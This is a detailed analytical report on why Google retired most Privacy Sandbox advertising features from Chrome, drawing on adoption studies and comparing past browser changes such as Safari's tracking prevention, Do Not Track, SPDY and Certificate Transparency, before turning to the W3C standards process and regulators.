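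The removals came in two consecutive versions of Chrome. Google's *Chrome 152* (2026), the release notes dated 25 August, lists the removal of Private Aggregation, which companies used to compile statistics across sites. Google's *Chrome 153* (2026), dated 8 September, lists the removal of Protected Audience, Attribution Reporting, Shared Storage and Related Website Sets. Neither lists Topics, but a Google status page updated on 18 November records all of these features, including Topics, as removed from Chrome. The page does not mention the stub, so some trace of Topics may remain. Google was still phasing out the Android versions.

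In 2023, Rick Byers predicted that Chrome could probably withdraw Topics without breaking any websites. The record so far supports this, since the team had reported no broken sites by mid-June 2026, though the main removal steps had not yet happened.

But the removal was easy partly because the programme had failed. Advertisers could fall back on third-party cookies, which, according to the removal request, would still allow interest-based advertising. If Google had removed the cookies in 2024, publishers would probably have come to earn part of their income through Topics and Protected Audience. Withdrawing those features would then have cost them money, even if every page still loaded.

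Removing the features was also slow. Google removed Protected Audience from Chrome almost 11 months after announcing its retirement. Topics was still reporting users' interests in June 2026, nearly two years after Google dropped the plan that had been its main justification.

### The cookies that stayed

In February 2024, AdCo, the advertising company in the walking boots example, can still use its cookie K7F42 with 99% of Chrome's users. To use Protected Audience, it has to write bidding code that runs inside the browser and find publishers willing to hold the auctions there. For now, this work can benefit AdCo only with the remaining 1%. It becomes worthwhile if Google removes the cookies for everyone, which Google has already postponed more than once.

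After Google announced that cookies would stay, use of Protected Audience collapsed. According to Chromium's removal request, calls that added a user to an advertiser's interest group fell almost 100-fold, and calls that started an auction more than tenfold. Hardly any of the remaining auctions produced a winner. This is Google's own account, but the independent crawl by Grib and colleagues is consistent with it. They saw Protected Audience fall from about 8% of sites to nearly zero between late June and early August 2025. That was a few months after Google dropped the cookie prompt and well before it announced any retirements.

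Several of the retired features also had little purpose in a browser that kept third-party cookies. Related Website Sets, which let a company declare that several sites belonged to it, was designed for a browser without those cookies, according to Chromium's request to remove it. The removal request for Private Aggregation describes a similar origin.

Grib and colleagues conclude that the decline reflected a lasting lack of uptake, not a reaction to the retirement announcement. Their data support the claim that the announcement did not cause the decline. A lasting lack of uptake is harder to establish, because the crawl began in June 2025, 11 months after Google abandoned the removal of cookies. The crawl cannot show whether companies would have kept going if the removal had stayed on schedule.

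The longer record from Beugin and colleagues covers that period, but it is not quite clear about when use levelled off. In their results, use had levelled off by the third quarter of 2024, which would fit a reaction to the April postponement and the July cancellation. In their introduction, they write that most features had reached their maximum use before Google postponed the removal. They also cite a study by Maximilian Zöllner, Anja Feldmann and Ha Dao, who found that the growth of CHIPS was slowing before the July announcement. Companies may have stopped believing in the deadline before Google cancelled it, or nearly every company with a reason to try the features may already have done so.

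If it was the second, the features might have stayed at a modest level even if the deadline had held. The data cannot settle this, because Google never carried out the removal that the features depended on.

### Comparing the features that survived

The lack of support from other browsers doesn't fully explain which features Google dropped, because the features it kept are not exactly the ones that other browsers adopted. The table gives each feature's highest quarterly share of page loads, as measured by Beugin and colleagues.

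| Feature | Google's decision | Peak share of page loads | Also in Firefox and Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-Agent Client Hints | Keep | 62.0% | No |
| CHIPS | Keep | 34.5% | Yes |
| Attribution Reporting | Retire | 23.1% | No |
| Topics | Retire | 14% | No |
| Protected Audience | Retire | 5.7% | No |
| Fenced Frames | Keep at first, later remove | 5.2% | No |
| Private State Tokens | Keep | 5.2% | No |
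| FedCM | Keep | 3.4% | No |

CHIPS fits the theory best. A developer adds one word to a cookie, and the same cookie then works in all three engines. It probably helped that other browsers supported CHIPS, as Grib and colleagues argue, but also that it took little effort and did not require anyone to give up ordinary cookies.

For the same reason, its wide use is weak evidence of better privacy. Beugin and colleagues found that partitioned cookies made up only 6.7% of third-party cookies on average. In the European crawl, other companies still set ordinary cookies on at least 70% of sites. Of the sites where Google's DoubleClick was present, it set partitioned cookies on about 12% and ordinary ones on about 55%. AdCo can likewise set a partitioned cookie at the newspaper, keep K7F42 next to it, and follow the woman with the boots as easily as before.

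Grib and colleagues ran the same crawl with Firefox, which partitions third-party cookies whether or not the company setting them asks for it. They found no unpartitioned third-party cookies except on about 2.5% of sites, where the crawler had apparently mistaken the site's own cookies for third-party ones. The protection came from Firefox's default setting, and Chrome never changed its own default.

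User-Agent Client Hints is the clearest example of a feature that became widely used without the support of several browsers. Browsers used to send every website a line of text, called the User-Agent, that could include the browser's version, the operating system and the device. This helped trackers to fingerprint people, so Chrome shortened the line. The new API lets a site ask for the missing details. Neither Firefox nor Safari supports it, according to Beugin and colleagues, but it was on 62% of page loads in early 2026.

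With Client Hints, Google did remove the old source of information, as it had threatened to, and the replacement spread. This supports the view that the advertising features could not spread while cookies remained. But the comparison is imperfect, because Client Hints gives companies back much of what they lost. Google considered limiting how much identifying information a site could collect, a proposal called the Privacy Budget, but dropped it, and Chrome now grants every request for the extra details. Topics and Protected Audience were supposed to give companies less than cookies did, so they might have spread more slowly than Client Hints even if cookies had been removed.

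Beugin and colleagues conclude that companies are abusing Client Hints for fingerprinting. The most common callers are scripts from the tracking, advertising and analytics services of Google, Meta and Microsoft. An earlier study by Asuman Senol and Gunes Acar found that most calls came from trackers and advertisers, and that the results were routinely sent to outside servers. Some callers detect bots and spam, so a call alone does not prove that a company is building a fingerprint. Still, Client Hints, which came from a privacy programme, became a common way to get identifying details that browsers had begun to withhold.

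When Chavez announced that Google would keep FedCM, he wrote that CHIPS and FedCM had "seen broad adoption, including support from other browsers". But FedCM was used on at most 3.4% of page loads, about a quarter of the peak for Topics, which Google retired for low adoption. Google noted on its status page for the same day that no other browser supported FedCM yet. Chavez may have been referring to Mozilla, which was building a prototype, and Apple, which had expressed general support.

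The raw percentages are not directly comparable, however, because an advertising script can call Topics on any page with an advertisement, whereas a site needs FedCM only when someone signs in. FedCM could appear on a small share of page loads and still handle a large share of sign-ins, but neither study measured its share of sign-ins. The comparison does show that Google cannot have chosen which features to keep by page loads alone.

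A better explanation is that CHIPS, FedCM and Private State Tokens remain useful whether or not Chrome blocks third-party cookies. Private State Tokens, for example, let one site vouch to another that a visitor is probably human. Topics and Protected Audience, by contrast, mainly offered a more private way to do what cookies already did. This is an inference from eight features with very different purposes, and Google had other reasons to weigh. It also cited other browser engines' lack of interest as a reason for removing Topics. Other browsers' opposition may therefore have done more to influence Google's decision to give up than companies' decision to join.

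### Complexity, consent and regulators

The advertising features were hard to adopt, and those that required more work generally had fewer users. Protected Audience required advertisers, auction companies and publishers to change their systems together. RTB House, an advertising company, tested it between April and August 2022 and reported showing more than seven million advertisements with it, but saw only Google and Criteo running other tests. Auction companies were prioritizing other projects or waiting for details, and publishers were largely unaware of the trial. Google still officially planned to remove the cookies at the time, so its later decision to keep them cannot explain the low participation.

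Topics required much less of a company than Protected Audience did. A December 2023 crawl found up to three times as many calls to Topics as to Protected Audience, which Beugin and colleagues attribute to Topics' simplicity. But complexity does not explain why growth stopped in 2024, because the features were no harder to use than a year earlier.

Neither adoption study shows whether the features sold advertising well enough, because neither measured prices, sales or publishers' income. The auctions without winners in late 2025 are weak evidence on this question, because most of the bidders had left by then and an auction with no bidders fails however good its design is.

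Publishers using the features generally still needed a consent banner in Europe, so the features lacked one advantage that more private advertising might have offered. Under Google's own guidance, nearly all of the features required consent, because they read data stored on the user's device and European rules generally require consent for that, with narrow exceptions such as preventing fraud. In 2023 Google also asked Chrome users in the European Economic Area and the UK for approval before it gave them Topics.

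A company that used Topics in Europe therefore needed consent, just as it did for cookies, and also faced some legal uncertainty about a new technology. In an earlier crawl, Alberto Verna and colleagues often found Topics running before the visitor had agreed to anything. Grib and colleagues found some features running even after the visitor had refused, though they attributed this more to immature and inconsistent deployment than to deliberate evasion.

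Consent rules probably reduced use of the features in Europe, but they are unlikely to have stopped companies from switching from cookies. The December 2023 crawl visited the same sites from Amsterdam and New York and found far fewer attempts to add users to interest groups on the Amsterdam visits. However, the HTTP Archive crawls from the United States, and use of most of the features was limited there too. Cookies remained common under the same European rules, which gave companies no reason to switch.

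The regulators' role is the hardest to judge. Google abandoned its plan to remove cookies while it was still bound by its promises to the British competition authority. The authority's scrutiny may have made removal slower or riskier, but the adoption figures don't show why Google changed its mind. Any effect on advertising companies would have come mostly through the cookie decision, since the authority did not tell those companies which features to use.

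Both groups think a different kind of regulation could have helped. Grib and colleagues conjecture that only regulation could force a major shift towards private advertising. Beugin and colleagues list legal requirements as one of several possible incentives, along with greater public awareness and protections in competing browsers. Neither study tested whether regulation would work, but the idea fits the evidence on incentives. A rule restricting third-party cookies in every browser would have recreated the pressure that Google withdrew, and no single company could have cancelled it.

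### Evaluation and trust

Beugin and colleagues make nine recommendations, the first of which is reproducible evaluation before release. Their main example of what goes wrong without it is Topics, which Chrome shipped two years before Google released a synthetic set of user profiles that outsiders could study.

Earlier evaluation would have helped with the dispute over whether Topics was private enough, and might have exposed flaws while they were still easy to fix. It probably would not have saved the feature while advertising companies still had the cookies. A recommendation more relevant to those companies is that a developer should demonstrate a proposal's value at the start, so that early adopters commit to it for the long term and others follow.

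The researchers also object to the enrolment scheme because it was unclear how anyone would enforce the companies' promise or what would happen to a company that broke it. They prefer a design that companies cannot exploit. That is better where possible, but an advertising feature that reveals anything about a person's interests will be hard to make completely safe. Similarly, they say a browser could check for the user's consent before it returns any data, so that the protection no longer depends on each website's banner.

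Grib and colleagues expect companies to be reluctant to adopt future privacy proposals from Google, and perhaps from other developers, because the plan to remove cookies came to nothing. This is a judgement about incentives. They did not survey the companies, and their data end only six months after the retirement announcement. They did find that use of the surviving features did not rise after Google promised to keep them. That could be a sign of distrust, but companies that had no use for FedCM or Private State Tokens before the announcement had no new reason to want them afterwards.

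Fenced Frames are a more direct reason for caution. The feature put an advertisement in a sealed part of the page so that neither the page nor the advertisement could read the other's data. Google designed it largely for use with Protected Audience and Shared Storage, and in October 2025 listed it among the features it would continue to support. Use then fell from 4.8% of page loads in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026. In a W3C design review in July 2026, Clark (2026) asked for a fuller explanation of why another proposal left out Fenced Frames, since Google's status page indicated that they were staying. By 18 November the same page listed them for removal.

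Google is now working with other browser makers on a W3C standard for measuring the effect of advertisements, and Chavez wrote that feedback from companies that had built on Attribution Reporting would inform it. Those companies have already adapted their systems to a Google design that is no longer in Chrome, and will have to decide whether to adapt them again for the new standard.

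## When has shipping before agreement worked on the web?

Browser makers have often changed the web without waiting for affected companies to agree, and several of those changes lasted. Safari and Firefox began blocking tracking cookies by default despite advertisers' protests. Google added its own faster way of loading pages to Chrome years before it became a standard, and later forced the companies that issue website certificates to publish the certificates they issued. Microsoft had less success when it switched on a "Do Not Track" signal in Internet Explorer 10, because advertisers refused to honour it.

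These cases differ mainly in how much each feature depended on other companies and whether those companies had a reason to cooperate.

### Tracking protection in Safari, Firefox and Brave

Safari has restricted third-party cookies since its launch in 2003. At first it refused them only from companies whose own sites the user had never visited, according to *COOKIEGRAPH* (2022), a study of tracking cookies. In 2017 Apple added Intelligent Tracking Prevention (ITP), which used machine learning on the user's device to identify companies able to follow people between sites. According to WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention*, Apple's announcement, the treatment of such a company's cookies depended on when the user had last clicked or typed something on the company's own site:

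- In the past 24 hours: the cookies worked as before, so that people could use an account with one company to sign in elsewhere.
- Between one and 30 days ago: Safari kept a separate set of the company's cookies for each site the user visited.
- Longer ago, or never: Safari deleted them.

AdCo, the advertising company in the walking boots example, has no site that anyone visits on purpose. If the shopper uses Safari, her browser deletes the cookie K7F42, and AdCo can no longer use it to recognize the person reading the sports page as the one who looked at boots yesterday. The shop, the newspaper and AdCo don't have to do anything for this to work, and they can't veto it, because the browser stores the cookie and sends it back.

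Six advertising trade groups tried to stop the release. In an open letter of 14 September 2017, published in PR Newswire's *Major Ad Trade Groups Release Joint Letter Outlining Deep Concerns* (2017), they called Apple's approach "unilateral and heavy-handed" and predicted that it would "sabotage the economic model for the Internet". The new Safari was due on the Mac 11 days later, according to MacRumors' *Advertising Groups Ask Apple to 'Rethink' New Cookie Tracking Standards* (2017), and Apple went ahead. In a later letter published by the 4A's, *An Open Letter from the Digital Advertising Community*, the industry complained that Safari 11 had broken many of its traditional tools. The chief executive of Criteo, an advertising company, blamed ITP for the loss of more than 20 million in revenue, according to *Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022). These complaints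 came from opponents with money at stake, but they are decent evidence that the protection worked.

Firefox followed on 3 September 2019, when Mozilla began blocking cookies from known trackers by default (Mozilla, *Firefox Release Notes*, 2019). About a year later, Mozilla counted 3.4 trillion blocked cookies. Because a list misses any tracker that isn't on it, Mozilla later gave every website its own "cookie jar" (Mozilla, *Firefox rolls out Total Cookie Protection by default to more users worldwide*). The Firefox crawl by Grib and colleagues is independent evidence that this works. Safari began blocking all third-party cookies in March 2020. By then, the Tor Browser already did so and Brave had only a few exceptions left, according to WebKit's *Full Third-Party Cookie Blocking and More*.

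Blocking cookies did not end tracking. Some trackers moved their identifiers into storage belonging to the site the user was visiting. Others briefly sent users through their own sites on the way to another page, which Mozilla's *Latest Firefox rolls out Enhanced Tracking Protection 2.0* calls redirect tracking. Apple and Mozilla had to keep releasing countermeasures.

Researchers at Google, an Apple competitor, showed that ITP also had a flaw that let a site track people using ITP's record of which companies to block. Apple thanked them, and its move to blocking every third-party cookie fixed the flaw, because blocking any one cookie then revealed nothing. Apple could make this change by updating its own browser.

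### Do Not Track

The advertisers' 2017 letter made a complaint about cookies that the industry had made about Microsoft's Do Not Track signal five years earlier, in almost the same words. In October 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), the industry's self-regulatory body, objected to the "machine-driven" signal because it "does not represent user choice; it represents browser-manufacturer choice", as Next TV's *DAA Won't Support Microsoft's Default Do Not Track* reported. That objection was enough to make Microsoft's feature nearly useless in 2012, but it did not stop Apple in 2017.

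Do Not Track (DNT) is a message that a browser attaches to its requests, asking the recipient not to track the user. Zimmeck (2026), in *Remarks on the Relevance of Privacy Expectations for Default Opt-out Settings*, traces it to a 2007 campaign for a national list like the one for unwanted telephone calls. The US Federal Trade Commission recommended a browser setting in 2010, and a W3C working group began writing a standard. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Sets Do Not Track as Default in Internet Explorer 10*, the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA) agreed at a White House event in February 2012 that its members would honour the signal as long as no browser made it the default.

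Microsoft announced on 31 May that Internet Explorer 10 would turn on Do Not Track (DNT) by default. It cited a survey in which 68% of respondents were "Not OK" with targeted advertising, and argued that somebody has to choose the default. On 9 October the Digital Advertising Alliance said it would not penalise members for ignoring the signal, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2012). Even Roy Fielding, a co-editor of the DNT standard, wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server, ignore the signal from Internet Explorer 10. The Apache project reversed the patch a few weeks later.

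With Do Not Track on, the shopper's browser still sends K7F42 to AdCo, along with a request not to use it for tracking. The browser can't detect whether AdCo complies. If AdCo does, it loses money to any competitor that ignores the request. A 2013 California law required sites only to disclose how they responded to the signal, and most disclosed that they ignored it.

Microsoft gave advertisers a reason to abandon their promise to honour Do Not Track (DNT) when it turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer, but there is little sign that they would have kept the promise otherwise. The Independent's *Microsoft turns off 'Do Not Track' as default Internet Explorer setting* reported that few advertisers honoured DNT afterwards. Microsoft (2015) dropped the default that April, and DNT did not recover. When Apple removed DNT from Safari in 2019, its engineers wrote that the vast majority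 of websites had not changed their behaviour even for users who had turned the signal on themselves.

The W3C group closed without publishing a standard, partly because too few companies had deployed Do Not Track. WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention 2.1* reports Apple's view that the setting was "misleading and ineffective". If anything, the setting helped trackers slightly, because whether someone had turned it on was one more detail they could use to fingerprint that person's browser.

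### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) sends a similar short message, but some laws require businesses to act on it. Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck, who wrote the DNT history above, proposed it with a group including Mozilla, Brave, *The New York Times* and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, according to *Technical Report* (2025), a survey of Privacy Sandbox research. In California, a business covered by the state's privacy law must treat the signal as an instruction to stop selling or sharing that person's data. The attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have all brought enforcement actions, and California will require every browser to include the setting from 2027 (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, 2026). GPC is still a draft at the W3C, so legislators gave it legal force before the standard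 was finished.

Legislators also had to settle the question Microsoft raised about defaults, and they reached different answers. Colorado's rules prohibit a browser that comes with a device from sending the signal by default, while California treats choosing a privacy-protecting product as choosing to opt out. Zimmeck argues that a browser marketed for its privacy should be allowed to turn the signal on by default, even if it comes pre-installed.

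The law has produced partial compliance with Global Privacy Control. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang et al., 2025) examined sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing data and published a machine-readable record of each visitor's opt-out status. In April 2024, 45% of them (1,620 of 3,566) recorded the opt-out everywhere they should have, compared with 44% four months earlier.

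Aziz and Wilson (2026), in *One String to Rule Them All*, visited 7,896 popular sites from Californian IP addresses in late 2025. About 47% of the sites that used either of the advertising industry's two systems for passing on consent recorded Global Privacy Control (GPC) as an opt-out. An earlier study, with a different sample, found 15% for the newer system in April 2024.

A site may record an opt-out but change little about what it does. Aziz and Wilson tried several ways of opting out and found that, depending on the method, 54% to 60% of the sites they compared loaded fewer advertising files, but almost none stopped loading them entirely. Some of that drop may be ordinary variation, because the researchers ran only one crawl without an opt-out for comparison. A site that still loads advertising files does not necessarily break the law, because California lets companies keep receiving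 data as "service providers" under a contract that limits its use. Even so, legal force seems to have achieved more than DNT's voluntary promises did, but much less than Safari achieved by withholding the cookie.

### Self-contained measures and cooperative mechanisms

Safari's cookie blocking is a self-contained measure, because it makes Safari's own users harder to track even if no other company changes what it does. DNT is a cooperative mechanism, which benefits its users only if other parties implement, read or honour it. Protected Audience, the Privacy Sandbox feature for retargeting, was also cooperative, since both advertisers and publishers had to use it.

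A self-contained measure can still cost others money, as it did Criteo. It can also include a part that requires others to cooperate. Safari's blocking broke some legitimate uses of cookies, such as sign-in boxes supplied by another company, so Apple built the Storage Access API, which lets such a company ask for access to its cookies. Developers had to change their sites to use the API, and Apple took it to a W3C group.

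A feature that runs inside one browser and needs no cooperation from others can still affect them. Writing for Brave, a competitor of Google, Snyder argued in *Privacy And Competition Concerns with Google's Privacy Sandbox* that changes to the dominant browser "leak" into the others. The TAG later shared this worry about Topics.

### SPDY, a cooperative mechanism that spread

HTTP is the protocol browsers use to request pages from servers. In the version used in 2009, each connection generally handled one request at a time, so a browser loading a page with dozens of images had to fetch them in turn or open several connections. That November, Google announced SPDY, which carried many requests at once over a single connection and compressed the repetitive information attached to them.

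SPDY was a way to make pages load faster, not a protection, but like a cooperative mechanism it depended on others, because both the browser and the server had to support it. Google controlled both Chrome and the servers behind its search engine, Gmail and YouTube, so users could benefit before any other company adopted SPDY. When Chrome connected to a server without SPDY, it used ordinary HTTP and the page loaded as before.

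Other companies then had their own reasons to adopt SPDY. A site that installed it loaded faster for its visitors, whether or not competitors installed it too. Twitter began using it in 2012, Firefox turned it on by default the same year, and Microsoft and Apple later added it to their browsers.

In 2012 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises the internet's protocols, invited proposals for a new version of HTTP. It received several, including one from Microsoft, and chose SPDY as the starting point. Its working group then changed SPDY substantially. That September, security researchers demonstrated an attack called CRIME, which could recover a user's login cookie by observing how well SPDY compressed it, so the group replaced the compression with a new method designed to resist such attacks. Martin Thomson, who later worked on Mozilla's analysis of Topics, edited the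 final specification, with two of SPDY's designers at Google as co-authors.

The IETF published the result as HTTP/2 in May 2015, and Google removed SPDY from Chrome a year later. Poul-Henning Kamp, who wrote a widely used web cache, complained that the IETF had started from Google's prototype without properly considering what a new HTTP should do. Shipping first gave Google's design a head start, but other engineers could still change it, and Google replaced its own version with theirs.

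### Certificate Transparency, the hard case

When a browser connects securely to a website, the site sends a certificate, a file showing that it controls its domain name. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Browsers trust many authorities, and generally any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and obtained a false certificate for Google's sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran.

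Google's engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that makes false certificates easier to discover:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority submits it to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within a day.
3. The authority attaches the promises to the certificate.
4. The browser checks the signatures and rejects the certificate if they are missing.
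5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested.

Certificate Transparency needed the cooperation of certificate authorities, because Chrome could check a log's promise to record a certificate only if an authority had obtained one. Yet it succeeded without waiting for the authorities to volunteer. Few sites would buy certificates that produce a warning in Chrome, so Google could require authorities to log their certificates.

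Google tightened the requirement in stages. The IETF published the design in 2013 as an experimental specification, and in 2015 Chrome began requiring logging for the most expensive type of certificate. Later that year Google found through the logs that Symantec, one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission. Google then made Symantec log all its certificates. In 2016 it announced a deadline of October 2017 for all authorities, which it later postponed by about six months and then enforced. Since then Chrome has rejected publicly trusted certificates issued after 30 April 2018 that lack the required promises. Apple introduced a similar rule later in 2018, and Firefox in 2025.

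The browser's ability to verify compliance was as important as its power to punish. *COOKIEGRAPH* records that Internet Explorer once blocked third-party cookies from companies that did not supply a machine-readable privacy policy. Many companies got round this by sending text that satisfied the browser but did not describe what they did with the data. Google's text stated that it was not a policy. Chrome can check a log's signature mathematically, but no browser can inspect AdCo's servers to check whether the company has honoured a request not to track.

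Google could also have put pressure on AdCo by having Chrome refuse its third-party cookies, as Chrome refused unlogged certificates. Google probably found this harder because removing cookies threatened the income of publishers and advertising companies, and a regulator was watching Google as their competitor. Logging gave certificate authorities some extra work and made the names of some private servers public, but it left their business intact.

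### Conditions for success

Five well-known cases can't show how much weight each condition deserves, but they do suggest which ones matter.

| Release | Who had to cooperate | Could the developer enforce it? | Old option removed? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking protection | Nobody, for the basic protection | Yes, inside its own browser | Yes | Works, though trackers look for ways round it |
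| SPDY | Server operators | No | No | Became the basis of HTTP/2 |
| Certificate Transparency | Certificate authorities and log operators | Yes, by rejecting certificates | Yes, for new certificates | Compulsory in major browsers |
| Do Not Track | Websites and advertising companies | No | No | Abandoned |
| Global Privacy Control | Websites and advertising companies | No, but some states can | No | Partial compliance |

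Who bears the burden matters most when they are free to refuse it. Server operators had to install SPDY, but it made their sites faster. DNT relied on advertising companies to give up income for someone else's benefit. Apple imposed a large cost on the same industry, but didn't need its help.

When those who have to implement a mechanism gain little from it, someone must be able to enforce it. Enforcement requires a way to check compliance and a penalty large enough to deter violations. Chrome had both over certificate authorities. California officials can impose penalties, but they have to investigate companies one by one, which may be part of the reason compliance with GPC remains near half.

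Letting others revise the design helped SPDY because rival browser makers wanted a faster protocol and could improve Google's version. But inviting revisions is not enough when the companies that need to adopt a design have no reason to. The W3C was already working on Do Not Track when Microsoft turned it on by default, and years of further discussion did not persuade advertisers to honour it. Apple let others revise very little of its tracking protection, which still worked.

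If a replacement gives its adopters less than they had before, the old option has to be removed. HTTP/2 spread while older HTTP still worked because it was better for the sites that installed it. A certificate authority gained little from logging its certificates, so Chrome had to stop accepting unlogged ones. Topics and Protected Audience likewise offered AdCo less than K7F42 did, but Chrome continued to accept K7F42.

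## What could the W3C or a regulator require of Google?

The W3C could require very little of Google. It could set conditions for calling a feature a web standard, but Google could ship the feature anyway. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had more power. From February 2022 it held Google to binding promises about how it would design and test the Privacy Sandbox, and how long it would wait before removing third-party cookies from Chrome. But neither body could make Google remove the cookies, and the privacy benefit of the advertising features depended on that removal.

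### From an idea to a web standard

Daoust (2025), in *Process 2025*, traces the W3C's published rules back to 1999. The current version took effect on 18 August 2025. One group working under it is the Private Advertising Technology Working Group, which the W3C set up in November 2024 to design advertising features that protect privacy. Under the current rules and the W3C's *Private Advertising Technology Working Group Charter* (2024), a proposal goes through five stages:

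1. Engineers develop the idea in a community group, which anyone can join. The group's drafts are not W3C standards. The W3C's rules do not insist on this stage, but the advertising group expects most of its proposals to start there.
2. W3C staff put forward a charter for a working group, setting out what the group will produce and by when. The W3C's member organisations review it.
3. The working group publishes drafts and asks for wide review. The advertising group has to invite comments on accessibility, internationalisation, privacy and security, and from the TAG, at every major step.
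4. When the group thinks the design is complete, it publishes a Candidate Recommendation and gathers evidence that the feature works in real software.
5. The member organisations review that document. If they approve it, the W3C publishes it as a Recommendation.

The 2025 revision removed an extra step near the end, called Proposed Recommendation, without lowering the requirements, according to W3C (2025). It also added a period in which a charter's drafters must address comments before the members review it.

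To finish a specification, a W3C group must show adequate implementation experience, complete its wide review and formally address every issue raised, according to PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*. Under the advertising group's charter, at least two potential implementers should also express interest in a new feature before it enters the specification. The group should plan its tests from the earliest drafts.

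W3C working groups make decisions by consensus. A group's chairs judge whether a change has enough support, which need not be unanimous. A decision the advertising group makes in a meeting is provisional until members have had between one week and ten working days to object. If the chairs cannot find consensus, they may call a vote and record any formal objections.

A formal objection is a disagreement that the W3C has to answer. Under W3C guidance, staff first try to resolve it by finding a solution that nobody objects to. If they can't, a Council decides whether to uphold or overrule the objection. The Council consists of the TAG, the W3C's chief executive and the Advisory Board, an elected body that specialises in procedure. The W3C (2023) considered putting each objection to a vote of all its members, but feared that this would turn every case into a political campaign. It also decided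 against hearing only complaints about broken rules, because most objections are both procedural and technical.

Objectors rarely win at this stage. A W3C index lists ten completed cases under the formal procedure. The Council overruled the objections in five and upheld one, which concerned declaring an old device-vibration standard obsolete. In three more, everyone entitled to sit on the Council accepted the staff's recommendation or gave up their seat. In the tenth, the Council handed the decision to the chief executive. The index probably understates how often objections lead to changes, because it leaves out any that staff resolved earlier.

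The W3C has a separate policy for patents. A company that joins a working group agrees to license, free of charge, any of its patents that others would need to build the standard, unless it excludes a particular patent within a set period. Without this promise, a browser maker could help write a standard, wait for its rivals to build it and then demand payment. Community groups ask for less, since contributors mainly license what they contributed.

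### Where Topics stopped

Topics never got beyond the first stage. Google published its draft as an individual proposal in a community group on private advertising, and no working group ever adopted it. The TAG's review did not advance Topics to a later stage, because a developer can ask for a review at any point.

When Google began turning Topics on for Chrome users in July 2023, the W3C had no working group for such a feature. The W3C set up its advertising working group 16 months later. The group's charter commits it to one specification, for measuring the effect of advertisements, and mentions interest-based advertising only as a potential area for later work.

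Topics would have had trouble in that group anyway, because Apple, Mozilla and Brave had all declined to implement it. The charter requires two interested implementers but does not require them to use different engines, so a second browser built on Chromium might technically have been enough. But the chairs would still have had to find consensus, and browser makers opposed to Topics could have joined the group.

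### Eight conditions behind the process

In its rules, the W3C (2023) named consensus, review by members and the public, implementation experience and approval by the membership as ways to produce good and fair standards. These depend on other conditions, some of which come from how the web is built. The table lists eight such conditions, inferred from the W3C's rules and the behaviour of browser makers.

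| Condition | What it means | Did it hold for Topics? | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several independent implementers | Separate organisations write their own code for the same feature | No, only Google adopted it among the makers of the three main engines | Refusals by Apple and Mozilla kept Topics out of Safari and Firefox |
| A shared interface that makes incompatibility costly | Websites send the same commands to every browser, so differences between browsers cost somebody time, money or users | Weakly, because pages worked without Topics | Little pressure on either side to compromise |
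| Public drafts and test suites | Anyone can read a design while it is changing and check a browser's code against it | Yes, although Google often evaluated privacy on data that outsiders could not see | Critics found problems before the launch |
| Published positions | Browser makers declare which proposals they support or oppose | Yes | Chromium's approvers knew that two rival engines opposed Topics |
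| Independent design review | People outside the proposing team examine the design | In part, because the TAG was still reviewing Topics when Google got approval to ship | Google had to defend the design in public |
| A procedure for objections | A dissenter can demand a decision from someone other than the proposer | No, because the launch was not a W3C decision | Nothing for Topics, but objections held up the W3C's advertising group |
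| Patent commitments | Companies promise not to charge others for patents needed to build the standard | Only the narrower community-group terms | Little, because the rivals did not want to build Topics |
| A neutral host | An organisation that no competitor controls keeps the documents and runs the discussion | For the debate, but Google controlled the launch | A public record of the dispute |

Browser makers normally need one another mainly because websites rely on a shared interface. If Chrome and Safari disagreed about how to display a payment form, shops would have to write two versions and would complain to both companies. Topics caused no such trouble because pages worked without it, so Google could go ahead alone, and Apple and Mozilla could refuse, without losing much.

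Formal objections slowed the W3C's work but not Google's. A member can object to a W3C decision, such as approving a charter, but the Chromium project decides what Chrome launches. Advertising companies objected to the charter for the advertising group in September 2022, and the group did not start until November 2024. Google shipped Topics, Protected Audience and Attribution Reporting between those dates.

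The W3C could therefore refuse to make Topics a standard, but it could not stop Google from releasing it. Being a standard has some value, because developers then know that a feature has been reviewed and comes with promises about patents. But it would not have given AdCo, the company in the walking boots example, a reason to give up its cookie.

### Complaints about who runs the W3C

Some advertising companies distrusted the W3C as well as Google. One was 51Degrees, a data company and founding member of the Movement for an Open Web, the campaign group that had complained to the CMA. 51Degrees (2022) formally objected to the advertising group's charter. In another filing, 51Degrees (2022) complained that a proposed chair had rejected a request about the time allowed for review. It argued that the W3C was eroding confidence in its impartiality by failing to follow its own procedures.

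In the W3C's *Formal Objection (charter review 2022)* (2022), another member, whose name the public copy leaves out, saw "a high risk of restricting competition" in the charter. A year later, an objector complained in the W3C's *Formal Objection (charter review 2023)* (2023) that the text had not materially changed, and cited court evidence of a December 2018 meeting between the chief executives of Apple and Google. The objector evidently suspected that the two companies were less independent of each other than they appeared.

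Critics quoted in Digiday's *Fears of Big Tech bias underpin debates around W3C’s Attribution API* argue that taking part in working groups requires so many hours that it favours large companies. The charter gives this some support, since chairs, editors and test leads are expected to contribute half a working day a week, a far larger share of staff time for a firm with ten engineers than for Google. Google, Mozilla and Meta each supply two of the six editors of the group's main specification.

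AdExchanger's *A potential new crew could bring a more diverse POV* reported that James Rosewell, co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, had proposed a new W3C interest group to bring in a wider range of views. Interest groups mainly discuss and evaluate technologies, so even a successful one would have left others to draft the standards.

The W3C formally overruled the objections to the charter. The Council had delegated the case to the chief executive, and Le Hégaret (2024) announced the decision on 12 November 2024, the day the group's charter began. Aram Zucker-Scharff, one of the group's chairs, gave Digiday a fuller defence, emphasising that many kinds of organisation review the work and that the TAG checks it for security problems.

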